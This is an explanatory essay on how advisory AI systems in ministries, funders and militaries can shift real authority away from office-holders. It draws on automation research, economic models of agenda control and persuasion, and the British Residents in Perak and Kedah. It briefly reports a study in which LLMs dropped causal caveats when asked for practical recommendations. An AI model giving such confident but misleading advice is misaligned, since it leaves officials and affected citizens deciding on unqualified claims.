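# How AI advisers in government, finance and the military can shift power and decisions

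## What does an advisory AI system do?

An advisory AI system informs, recommends or drafts while a person or body, the office-holder, keeps the formal right to decide. The office-holder may be a minister, a judge, a commander or the board of a bank. Governments, financial firms and armed forces use such systems for work such as sorting grant applications and summarising laws. In higher-stakes uses, the United Arab Emirates has given its cabinet an AI adviser, and the US military finds targets with the help of a system called Maven. People still formally make the final choice in each case, but an adviser with no formal authority (the recognised right to decide) may hold a good deal of real authority (effective control over the decision).

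Advisory software comes in a few types. A risk score is a number, computed from past records, that estimates how likely an event is, such as a borrower defaulting or a defendant missing a court date. A decision support system gathers and ranks information or options for a person making a decision. Older decision support systems apply fixed rules or statistics within one field, and *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes them as standard in aircraft navigation, collision avoidance and weather prediction. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that answers questions, summarises and drafts in ordinary language. Chatbots run on LLMs. These types can be combined, so a caseworker's screen may show a risk score inside a decision support system, with a paragraph from an LLM explaining the score.

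### Informing, recommending, acting unless stopped

In 1978, the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a colleague, Verplank, devised a scale of "levels of automation" for how much a system hands over to the computer. They wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. In the nine-level version that Sheridan published in 2014, the computer at the lowest level offers no help. At higher levels it suggests many alternatives, then ranks them by priority, then recommends one, then carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At the sixth level, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the human.

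Most of what advisory AI systems do for institutions falls into three arrangements. In the mildest, the system supplies facts, summaries or estimates, and the office-holder draws the conclusion. Ukraine's digital ministry is testing software of this kind on government decrees. According to 24 Канал's *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A future without errors"), the software produces a table that shows who gains from a decree and rates its effect on citizens and businesses as positive, neutral or negative.

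Some systems recommend an option and wait for the office-holder to agree before anything happens. Others act unless the office-holder vetoes the action. Strictly speaking, the second kind no longer gives advice, but it is relevant here because a system that only recommends can have the same effect, with no change to its software, if everyone approves its recommendations without reading them.

Research on cockpits and control rooms suggests that an institution's choice of arrangement matters. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Later work draws on it to distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites evidence that automating the first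 two can improve on unaided human performance even when the automation is only 70% reliable. Automating the selection of a decision is harder to get right, because the person must then choose whether to comply, and does well only if their trust matches the system's reliability. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) surveys the evidence and similarly concludes that automating the decision step brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other three.

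Software that only informs a ministry can still pose risks, because it affects what officials read. Information in a cockpit is often a measurement such as altitude or airspeed, whereas in a ministry it is a half-page summary of a forty-page file, and producing that summary means choosing what to leave out. Even Ukraine's table, which lists positives and negatives, is partway to a recommendation.

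### Five steps and 400 applications

Before a decision-maker in an institution signs off, somebody notices a problem, frames it, lists the options, recommends one and drafts the justification. An advisory AI system can contribute at each of these steps. Suppose a ministry runs a fund for local flood defences. It has 400 applications from towns and money for 60 of them, and a director signs the final list.

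An advisory system first looks for problems. Here, it reads all 400 files overnight and flags 31 in which building work seems to have started already, which the fund's rules forbid. Officials might have taken weeks to find these. The system does not flag that the poorest district in the country sent no application, because it reads only the files it receives. Real tools do similar work. One at the US Department of Labor picks out anomalies, delays and compliance issues in grant documents, according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*. A department document describes the tool's purpose as helping staff focus on what may need attention.

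Then the ministry has to decide what question the system should answer. Suppose two towns each ask for €2 million, one to protect 200 houses worth €500,000 each and the other to protect 600 houses worth €100,000 each. The first town ranks higher if the system scores the value of property protected (€100 million against €60 million), but the second ranks higher if it scores the number of homes. Someone, quite possibly a contractor, built one of those measures into the scoring template, and the director may never learn that there was a choice. Sometimes the question is set publicly. A member of Congress asked the White House budget director, Russell Vought, whether his office was building an AI tool to flag grants out of line with the administration's agenda. FedScoop reports that he replied that the office was "definitely working on technology, including AI", and that it would not replace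 the agency officials who make the determination.

In practice, an AI system that lists options also removes some of them. The invented system discards the 200 lowest-scoring applications and passes on the rest. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a close parallel in Britain, where a cybersecurity research network called CRANE used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before any person had read them. The network is supported by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funder.

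Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six freely downloadable LLMs score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils and compared the results with the scores of the original reviewers and panel members. The best model, run ten times with varied prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The model's correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Members of the final panels agreed more with each other (0.38) and less with the model (0.14). Yusuf concludes that the LLM scores are too weak to replace experts on the panel but might help to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection.

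Some arithmetic makes the 0.26 concrete. Assume that the ministry's system tracks expert reviewers as closely as that model did, and that scores follow a bell curve. Take the 60 applications that reviewers would on average have ranked highest. Cutting the bottom half by AI score removes about 20 of them. Drawing lots would remove 30. So the system beats a lottery, and a third of the best applications still never reach a human reader. (Yusuf tested fairly small models, and a stronger one may do better. The reviewers' ranking is also noisy, so some of those 20 are no great loss.)

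When people talk about AI advice, they usually mean the recommendation. The system ranks the remaining 200 and proposes the top 60. The director can simply approve the list, but to strike out number 14 she needs a reason, and preferably a case for giving the money to number 61 instead.

The last step is to justify the decision, in a memo for the minister and letters to 340 disappointed towns. LLMs are very good at producing this sort of text. Japan's Digital Agency is testing an application that drafts answers to questions from members of parliament. UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials’ parliamentary responses*, which relays The Japan Times, reports that the application generates several drafts within minutes, has one mode for explaining policy and another that takes political considerations into account, and predicts follow-up questions. Several Irish departments restrict this use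 of AI. According to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026), the transport department prohibits AI in drafting answers to parliamentary questions, and the finance department's interim strategy rules out generating memos for government, allowing AI only as an aid.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems become less cautious when drafting practical advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading LLMs statistical findings that showed a correlation but could not support a claim of cause and effect. Half of the 480 prompts asked for academic scrutiny and half for practical help. With the academic framing, the models warned against a causal reading in 91.7 to 100% of answers, depending on the model. With the practical framing, they did so in 6.7 to 18.3%. Only one of the 200 practical answers to requests for a concrete recommendation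 or a rationale included the warning. This is a working paper with six scenarios, all about companies adopting AI, so the exact rates may not carry over to flood defences. The same pattern would still be a problem for the ministry. If towns that won grants last time have since flooded less, the memo will probably credit the grants and may not mention a run of dry winters. In the experiment, a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in 71.4 to 100% of cases, but someone has to think to make that request.

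### Discretion, over-reliance and overrides

Discretion is the room an official has to choose between lawful courses of action. The director has no discretion over work that has already started, because the rules forbid funding it. If the rules otherwise tell her only to favour "the greatest benefit", she has wide discretion over the rest, but a scoring template that measures benefit by property value removes much of it before she considers the options.

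Over-reliance means following advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates it from trust because over-reliance is a behaviour and trust is a feeling. For example, a director who distrusts the system may still sign its list because they are short of time at the end of the week. The opposite failure, under-reliance, means ignoring good advice, and it also causes harm.

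Automation bias means relying too much on an automated system, either by acting on its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act uses the term for a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. That wording describes a director who funds a bad application on the system's advice better than one who never considers a district that didn't apply.

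The override rate is the share of recommendations that the office-holder rejects or changes. If the director strikes 3 names from the list of 60, it is 5%. People like this number because it is easy to collect, but on its own it reveals little about how well she reviews the list. She did her job perfectly if those 3 recommendations were the only bad ones, but she missed at least 9 if 12 were bad. A rate near zero can mean that the advice is excellent or that she is rubber-stamping it, which is approving it without any examination that could have led to refusal. The rate also leaves out the 200 applications that the system removed earlier, because nobody asked her to approve their removal.

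### Why advice seems safer than automated decision

There is a reasonable case for keeping AI in an advisory role. A person can refuse its advice. The European Commission's text of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output. A person is also answerable for the decision, which matters to a town that wants to appeal or a parliament that wants to question a minister. The Irish Times quotes Ireland's enterprise minister telling a member of parliament, "Staff remain 100 per cent responsible for all outputs." And a person who reviews the output can catch errors before they take effect. A fully automated decision has none of these safeguards unless someone adds them afterwards.

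Lawmakers have built on the same intuition. In its original wording, the European Commission's text of *Article 6* exempts a system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and lists preparatory tasks among the examples. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. The law firm Freshfields also interprets the EU's draft guidelines to mean that human involvement alone cannot keep a system out of the class, though the nature and degree of that involvement may support an argument that the system does only limited or preparatory work. In the ministry's view, discarding 200 applications might well count as preparation.

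Each of the three reasons rests on assumptions. Refusal is useful only if the office-holder has time to form a view, enough knowledge to form a good one, and no strong reason to avoid the trouble. Sheridan asked whether air traffic controllers, alerted by software to a possible collision, could drop another task, understand the situation, decide and communicate in time. Officials have longer to decide, but they are also short of time. Japan turned to AI drafting partly because 5,121 central government employees worked more than 100 hours of overtime a month in fiscal 2024, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. If an institution buys a system to save labour, any serious checking will reduce the amount saved.

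Holding the person who signs a decision answerable assumes that they could have known what was wrong with it and that an outsider can reconstruct the reasons for it. Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised this problem when the Estonian Research Council announced a trial of AI in evaluating funding applications. She argued in ERR News' *Prorector* that human experts declare their conflicts of interest and put their reputations at risk, whereas if AI output influences a decision, it may become harder to tell whether the decision is justified and lawful, and so harder to challenge. A signature on the letter usefully tells the rejected town whom to blame, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the town also needs to know why it lost.

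People can catch an AI system's errors only if they can recognise them and look in time. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* cites research in which people find AI errors harder to identify and correct as tasks grow more complex, and complex tasks are where officials most want help. One way to look for errors before they do harm is to test the system on past cases. UKRI plans to start with a retrospective trial that compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions its people made, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. CRANE left others to find any errors in its process. After a backlash from academics, the network agreed to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). The new review is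 a correction of sorts, but it came after the rejections and was possible because a funder can reopen a call.

An expert who makes a few important decisions a year, with staff to examine each one, could plausibly satisfy all of these assumptions. How often real office-holders do so is an empirical question.

### What breadth adds

Some advisory systems do one job, such as scoring flood risk. Their errors are confined to that subject, and the people who use them tend to know something about it. LLMs have made it possible for one adviser to work across many subjects and offices at once. Japan's government platform, Gennai, is available to about 180,000 employees and has some 40 applications, including ones for summarising documents, searching past parliamentary statements and researching laws, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform*. The Digital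 Agency has since added an agent that carries out a series of tasks on a single instruction, such as writing up a meeting, summarising the minutes and sharing them within a department.

A system that advises on many subjects is harder for one person to check. A minister may ask it about flood defences, pensions and a fisheries treaty in a single afternoon and get three answers in the same assured prose. Okumura notes that this consistent voice leaves users who cannot verify claims in a field with little means of judging the advice. A minister who knows pensions well and finds the system reliable on them has learned little about how reliable it is on fisheries.

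An advisory AI system also links the offices that use it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when several organisations procure the same AI system, shared vulnerabilities and habits of over-reliance can turn one failure into a widespread one. Shared-adviser risk is the risk that many institutions err together because they use the same or similar advisory systems. In the flood example, the finance ministry reviews the fund's budget and an audit office inspects its awards. If both consult the model that ranked the applications, three bodies may approve the list by relying on one model.

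## How can an adviser control a decision it cannot make?

Economists and political scientists have identified several ways someone without the right to make a decision can still determine the outcome. They were writing about people, such as subordinates, school officials and prosecutors, and some of their assumptions do not hold for an AI system.

### Approving what you haven't checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. At first neither can tell the candidate projects apart, and at least one would do serious harm. Each then investigates, and either learns what every project would yield or learns nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

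If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent thinks. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the project he likes best. She approves it because refusing would leave her with no project, and if she picked another blindly she might choose a harmful one. If neither is informed, the agent admits that he doesn't know, and no project goes ahead.

The agent therefore has real authority when he is informed and the principal is not, which has probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose e is 0.9. A principal with plenty of time might have an E of 0.8, so the agent settles 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the decisions. If she then has so much other work that E falls to 0.1, he settles 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them, even though the rules have not changed and she can still overrule him whenever she likes.

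Her approval is rational because their interests overlap. Aghion and Tirole call the overlap congruence and measure it with a number, α, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, α is the chance that both of them like the same project best. Suppose α is 0.7, her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and his is worth nothing to her when it differs. Without an agent, the overloaded principal can expect 0.1 × 100 = 10. With him she can expect 66.7, because approving proposals she hasn't checked adds 0.81 × 0.7 × 100 = 56.7. The principal with more time gains only 12.6 from having him. So the overloaded principal, who loses more control to the adviser, also benefits more from the advice.

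If some of the projects the agent prefers would harm the principal, she can no longer safely approve his choices blindly. She can still protect herself if his information is "hard", which in the model means she can verify it instantly and without effort. She then approves a project only once he has shown that it won't harm her. "Soft" information is a suggestion without evidence she can check. An AI system that rejects an application gives fairly hard information if it points to a dated photograph of building work, and soft information if it gives only a score of 0.83.

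The model also explains why people stop checking good advisers. A principal who learns the facts gets 100, while one who relies on the agent gets α × e × 100 on average. With the numbers above, learning the facts is worth 37. With an α of 0.95 and an e of 0.99, it is worth about 6, which may not justify an afternoon's work. Experiments are needed to show how much people check in practice. The principal also has to act on her own estimate of α, and once she stops checking, it is hard for her to notice that α has fallen, for instance because the vendor has updated the system.

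Aghion and Tirole list six factors that raise a subordinate's real authority, including overload, lenient rules and urgency. If a project loses value with every day of delay, the principal investigates only briefly, and if α is high enough she approves without looking. Having several superiors can also raise the subordinate's authority, since each gets only a share of the benefit from checking and would rather someone else did it, though several checkers may still do better than one if checking quickly becomes exhausting for any one person. Good performance measures let the principal pay the agent for results, so he tries harder and she has less reason to watch him. A superior may also want a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, because subordinates then show more initiative on the rest.

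Aghion and Tirole's central assumption fits an AI adviser, which often knows things that the office-holder could find out only with effort. Their account of motivation doesn't fit. In their model, the agent works harder when he expects to get his way, so the principal benefits from leaving him alone. They conclude that a firm does best when its managers have somewhat more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because this makes a promise not to interfere credible. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, reply that interference can also motivate people. Their example is Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box and whose designers often said that his involvement spurred them on. Neither effect applies to software, which does not search less thoroughly after a director rejects its results. An office-holder who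 stops checking an AI system gives up control and gets no extra effort in return.

The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model also admits when he knows nothing, but an LLM may well make a recommendation anyway. If the overloaded principal can't tell the difference, the adviser settles 90 decisions in 100 rather than 81, and the extra nine are guesses.

Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority, including counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. They warn that this count needs correcting, because subordinates won't propose what they expect their superiors to refuse. Override rates for AI need the same correction. If a developer tunes a system on a director's past decisions, it will stop recommending what she tends to strike out. Her override rate will then fall because the recommendations already reflect her wishes, so the drop doesn't show that the system has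 gained real authority.

### Take it or leave it

Agenda control is power over which questions and options reach the office-holder. Unlike the adviser's influence in that model, it works even when the office-holder is fully informed. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied it in local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, which Romer and Rosenthal call the status quo.

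Suppose a single voter wants spending to be 4 and cares only how far the outcome is from 4. If she rejects a proposed budget, spending stays at 0. A budget of 8 is as far from her ideal as 0 is, so she prefers anything between 0 and 8 to rejection. A proposer who wants 10 can therefore get just under 8, or exactly 8 if an indifferent voter says yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume. The voter has no false beliefs and knows that 4 would be better, but she can choose only between the proposal and 0.

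The proposer's power depends on how bad the fallback is. If spending would fall back to 3 instead of 0, the most he can get is 5. If it would fall back to 4, he can get nothing extra. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that a highway department that controls the proposal can build a more expensive bridge when the old one is in worse repair, although in standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. They also warned that "zero-base budgeting", a reform meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their whole budget afresh, could strengthen the agencies whose work legislators would never allow to stop.

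The director of the flood fund is in the voter's position if the software's list of 60 towns reaches her the day before the money lapses. She might prefer to change a quarter of the names, but rejecting the list would mean a year without flood defences, so she signs. If the rules let her carry the money over to the next year, she would be much freer to reject the same list.

Groups may be more exposed than individuals to an adviser that controls which proposals they consider. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each adapted to whatever the legislature has just passed. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many realistic settings, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the legislators look ahead and she can't commit herself to future proposals.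 She can do this because different majorities can pass different proposals. A minister who decides alone is safer, because every proposal has to satisfy the same person. A cabinet or board that votes on a series of AI-drafted options looks more like the legislature.

The proposer's monopoly is the assumption that fits AI least well. Romer and Rosenthal describe "barriers to entry" in the making of proposals as the crucial feature of the process, but anyone with an LLM can get ten more options in a minute. The monopoly survives where the office-holder can't rerun the process that produced the options, as with the 200 applications that the ministry's system discarded, or where she doesn't know what to ask for. The model also assumes that the proposer wants as much spending as possible and knows exactly what voters will accept. The mechanism can work without that motive. A scoring template that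 favours large projects, or a limit set by the vendor, can push every list in the same direction, and the office-holder goes along for fear of ending up with nothing. But without a proposer who knows the most she will accept, the result may not reach 8. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, so the arithmetic is better at explaining the mechanism than at predicting the size of its effect.

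### Choosing what to test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone who chooses which evidence to gather can change an office-holder's decision, even if the office-holder is free to choose any option and nobody lies to her. Its example is a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions. He decides what to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full result.

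If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely, she acquits everyone when the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts 30 when his investigation reveals the whole truth. He can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise test that comes out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A positive result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, because a negative result proves innocence. She knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions, but she still convicts on each positive result because she can do no better.

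The blunt test does not make her right more often. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases. With the test, all 40 of her acquittals are correct, as are 30 of her 60 convictions. That again makes 70, so only the prosecutor benefits from the test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a persuader gains whenever the decision-maker would not do what he wants by default and a small change in her beliefs would not change her action. He can then mix weak cases in with strong ones. A stricter standard of proof reduces the number of weak cases he can add. If the judge convicted only at 90% certainty, the prosecutor could add no more than about 3 innocent defendants to the 30 guilty ones, and she would convict 33 in 100. Robertson, who studied a judge with a strong aversion to wrongful convictions, likewise finds that the prosecutor benefits even if that aversion is extreme,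 provided he doesn't underestimate it.

In some ways this model suits software better than it suits prosecutors. The model assumes that the persuader reports every result, but a human who sees an unwelcome one will be tempted to bury it. A risk score applies one fixed rule to every case and reports the result. The persuader, if there is one, is whoever chose the rule. Suppose a contractor sets the threshold at which the ministry's system flags a town for having started work too early. A low threshold produces many flags, most of them false, and a cautious director may reject every flagged town. The contractor, without telling her anything untrue, has then decided how many towns lose their grants.

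LLMs fit the original model less well, because they can omit things or make mistakes when they report their findings. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers a middle case, in which an official report is genuine with some probability and is otherwise whatever message the leader prefers. The original model also assumes that the judge knows how accurate the test is. An official who has never seen a system's false-flag rate can't allow for it, so she may make mistakes that the judge would not. It is also hard to list every possible state of the world for a question such as whether to reform pensions. *Bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion in which an economist applies the model to persuasive AI, raises this difficulty.

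The persuader also has to know what the decision-maker already believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes this requirement by studying a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The designer of an advisory system with a log of past approvals would have similar information.

### Vague advice from a biased adviser

Sometimes the adviser already has the information and can say anything about it, true or false, without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when such an adviser's interests differ from the listener's, he reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that his advice can be more informative when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that such ranges exist, and the theorem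 stands.

Suppose the right amount to spend on a flood wall is between zero and €100 million, with every amount equally likely. Only the adviser knows it, and he wants the minister to spend €10 million more. If she believed his exact figures, he would add €10 million to each. She would expect this and subtract €10 million, so he would add €20 million, and soon she could learn nothing from his exact figures. But she can still believe a rougher report. Suppose he says only whether the right amount is below or above €30 million, and she spends the midpoint of that range, €15 million or €65 million. When the right amount is exactly €30 million, he wants her to spend €40 million, which is equally far from both. Below €30 million he prefers that she spend €15 million, and above it €65 million, so he has no reason to lie.

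Textbook versions of the model assume that losses grow with the square of the error. Under that assumption, an adviser who wants only €1 million extra can credibly tell the decision-maker which of up to seven ranges the right amount falls in, while one who wants €25 million extra can't credibly tell her anything.

The adviser doesn't get his extra money. Over many walls, the minister spends an average of 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 65 = €50 million, which is the average need. His bias makes her decisions less accurate, which hurts him too. Her knowledge of the bias protects her because, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) put it, she interprets the advice in light of it. A minister who believed his figures would overspend by €10 million every time.

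Most users of an AI adviser are closer to that second minister. They may not know whether the system is biased, or in which direction. Its answers also won't become vague when they stop serving the users' interests, because the system doesn't adjust them to anticipate how users will interpret them. It will print €47.3 million either way, and that precision is no evidence that the figure is unbiased. But a ministry can measure a fixed system's bias directly by running it on a hundred old walls whose costs it knows. This test would not work on a human adviser, who would notice it and answer honestly while it lasted.

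### Officials as experts

The sociologist Max Weber described the power of advisers in his account of bureaucracy, published after his death in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). Aghion and Tirole present their later mathematical model as following his approach. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber argues that a political master, whether a king, a parliament or the people, is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

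Weber thought officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know secret. In his view, they prefer a poorly informed parliament and resist its attempts to investigate. He also thought an absolute monarch is in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because an absolute monarch depends on the bureaucracy alone for information, whereas public criticism gives a constitutional king another way to control the experts.

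The gap in knowledge carries over to AI, and if one adviser covers every department, the minister is a dilettante facing a single expert on all of them. The rest of the comparison holds only partly. Frederick's officials could ignore him because they also carried out his orders. A system that only advises can't do this unless an institution also lets it act. Its workings may be secret even if the software has no motive to hide them, since the vendor may keep the design confidential and nobody may be able to trace how the system reached a given answer. Weber observed that private firms know their own business better than the state does, and that they keep secrets more safely in their books than the state does in its files. Both points apply to a ministry that rents its adviser from a company.

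Weber also argues that being indispensable is not the same as having power. If it were, he writes, slaves would have held power in every economy that ran on their labour. A ministry that can't function without its software, or without electricity, may still make its own decisions. Dependence gives a system influence over a decision when the system's output favours one answer and the people who receive it can't judge that answer for themselves.

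### Asking someone else

An obvious reply to all of these models is that the office-holder can get a second opinion. Rulers did so for centuries. Weber describes how they set up standing councils, partly to use the experts' knowledge and partly to keep the experts from controlling them. He writes that the ruler "keeps one expert in check by others". A minister today can put the same question to another AI system, or to a person who hasn't seen the first answer.

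Whether this helps depends first on what the rivals want. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between proposers would bring spending back to what the middle voter wants, but the single voter from their model gives a partial answer. A second proposer who also wants 10 makes no difference, because both would propose 8. But one who wants 0 can offer 2, which the voter prefers to anything above 6, so the first proposer has to come down to 6. The second can then offer 3, which forces the first down to 5, and they end up close to the 4 that the voter wants. In the courtroom, a second prosecutor makes no difference, but a defence lawyer with her own laboratory would retest the 60 defendants with positive results and could clear the 30 innocent ones.

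Rivals also have to make different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each get 10 yes-or-no questions in 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about the same question only once in 100, and they disagree on 18. The minister can look closely at those 18 and leave the rest. If both advisers run on the same underlying model, they may get the same 10 questions wrong and agree on all 100, which would falsely reassure her about those 10.

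She also needs a way to settle the disagreements. Often she won't be able to follow the technical argument, but she may know whom to trust. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who are unsure what an agenda setter wants and know less about the proposal than about the status quo. His model allows for credible endorsements by others. A minister might similarly rely on an engineer or an audit office whose interests she understands.

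Time is another limit. Weber thought the old councils disappeared because they were too slow once better communications and more technical work required quick, unambiguous decisions. AI removes part of that problem, since a second system can give its opinion in seconds. But reading the two opinions and deciding between them still takes as long as before. If the minister has time for 5 of the 18 disagreements, she will settle the other 13 by habit or by following whichever system she consulted first.

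AI can also strengthen an office-holder against her advisers. A minister who uses an LLM to question her department's submission, find the option it left out and explain the technical annex may be less of a dilettante than any of the rulers Weber described. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her E rises, but only to the extent that she can check what the LLM tells her. Otherwise she has a second adviser she can't check, which is still useful if the LLM and the department are biased in different directions.

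## When have human advisers come to govern?

The models of advice assume that the office-holder is free to refuse it. Some of the most powerful advisers on record worked for rulers who were not free to refuse, so their influence came from force as well as knowledge. Other advisers had only knowledge, and their influence varied widely.

### Perak and the Resident

In 1873 two men claimed to be sultan of Perak, a tin-producing state on the Malay peninsula, and rival groups of Chinese miners had taken sides. Britain, which governed the nearby Straits Settlements, wanted order. Under the Pangkor Engagement of January 1874, one claimant, Abdullah, became sultan and accepted a British officer called the Resident. The Colonial Office's *Memorandum showing the System under which British Residents have been appointed* (1879) includes the text of the agreement. Under its terms, officials would collect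 revenue and make appointments in the sultan's name, but the Resident's advice "must be asked and acted upon" on everything except Malay religion and custom.

Ministers in London thought of this as help for a willing ruler. But C. J. Irving, the only member of the governor's council to oppose permanent Residents, wrote that appointing them would make sense if Britain wanted to become "virtually the governing power", which he understood it did not. His minute survives in a despatch among the Colonial Office papers.

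Abdullah often ignored the advice. The Residents then began to decide serious matters themselves, and in 1875 a new governor, William Jervois, announced that British officers would run Perak in the sultan's name. Abdullah was forced to consent. James Birch, the first Resident, died in a disturbance that broke out when the British posted the proclamation, and a war followed. Jervois argued in his defence that the words "acted upon" had implied some control from the start. Lord Carnarvon, the minister at the Colonial Office, rejected that reading and insisted that the government had approved a system of advice.

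London then repeated the limits on the Residents' role. In May 1878, Douglas sent out a circular on the governor's behalf, *The Colonial Secretary to Her Britannic Majesty's Residents*, reminding the Residents that they were in the Malay states "as advisers, not as rulers". Three weeks later the governor, William Robinson, wrote privately to Hugh Low, the Resident in Perak, that the ruler could not lightly reject a Resident's advice, but that the fiction "that the Residents are merely advisers must be kept up". He called it a delicate task to tell a ruler that you are only there to advise him while making him feel that he must do as you advise.

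Low could do this because he had arrived in a country under military occupation, with its sultans in exile. The man whom Britain had put in their place often acknowledged to Low that he held his position only through British support. Low gave another reason for the Resident's power in a letter to Robinson held in the Colonial Office files: "we must first create the Government to be advised". Perak had hardly any administration to carry out a recommendation, so the Resident built one, and it answered to him. By 1879 it included 600 to 700 military police under his orders, in a state that the Colonial Office estimated had 30,000 to 80,000 people.

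Low also set up a State Council of Malay chiefs, Chinese leaders and British officers. Ipoh Remembered's *The Perak State Council* (1994), a local history, reports that he chose all its members and that it met at most ten times a year and approved most important decisions "as a matter of ritual". The historian Burns (1966) likewise concludes in *The Constitutional History of Malaya With Special Reference to the Malay States* that the British preserved Malay institutions largely to make the Residents' rule legitimate.

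The sultan had almost no role left by the time four of the states formed a federation in 1895. *The Constitutional History of the Malay States*, a memorandum Gibson wrote as the federation's legal adviser, quotes a 1903 description by William Treacher, then the senior British official there. According to Treacher, the sultan had stopped asking for advice long before 1895, and the Resident drew up budgets, built railways and appointed officials without consulting him. The two positions had "been reversed", with the Resident governing and asking for the sultan's advice when he thought it necessary. The federation treaty still described the British only as advisers.

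### The same clause in Kedah

Two other Malay states, Kedah and Johore, accepted British advisers on similar terms a generation later, but their rulers kept much more power. Johore's 1914 treaty had the same main principles as the Pangkor treaty, but according to a history of the policy in the Colonial Office papers, the advisers in Johore never tried to be anything but advisers. Cecil Clementi, the High Commissioner, told the Colonial Office in 1932 that the Residents' rule in the federated states had been an "unintentional aberration" from the treaties.

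A. C. Baker, the acting adviser in Kedah, explained the difference between Perak and Kedah in a memorandum that Clementi forwarded to the Colonial Office. Perak had no organised administration when its Resident arrived. Kedah already had one, with reasonably well-trained Malay officials, who resisted when the first adviser seemed to exceed his powers. By 1932 Malay officers held 47 senior posts of a kind that Europeans usually filled in the federated states. Baker described how the Malay Secretary to Government and a British assistant prepared routine papers so that the adviser had only to agree, suggest a decision or send the matter to the council. The adviser kept a minimal office and deliberately avoided building up a secretariat.

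Baker was praising a system he helped to run, so his account needs support from other sources. Mat Noor and Mohd Rus provide some in *Kedah Pasca Perjanjian 1923* ("Kedah after the 1923 agreement"). They find that the position of Malays in Kedah's administration was not substantially affected between 1923 and 1941, and that some institutions, including the Malay-majority council, grew stronger.

Baker also wrote that in recent years no adviser had needed to use the treaty to override the council. That is weak evidence of the council's independence, for the reason Aghion and Tirole gave about counting overrulings. Baker and the regent settled likely disagreements before each meeting, and the council knew that Britain could insist.

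The comparison is still unusually informative, because Britain could have used force in either state, but only Kedah had officials who could do the work without the adviser. The states differed in other ways too. Kedah grew rice, while Perak had tin that investors wanted, and the British had had decades to learn from Perak. Baker admitted that Kedah's more independent administration was not quite as efficient as the federated states', but he thought an adviser had to accept this and avoid the "easy form of immediate efficiency" that came from having Europeans do everything.

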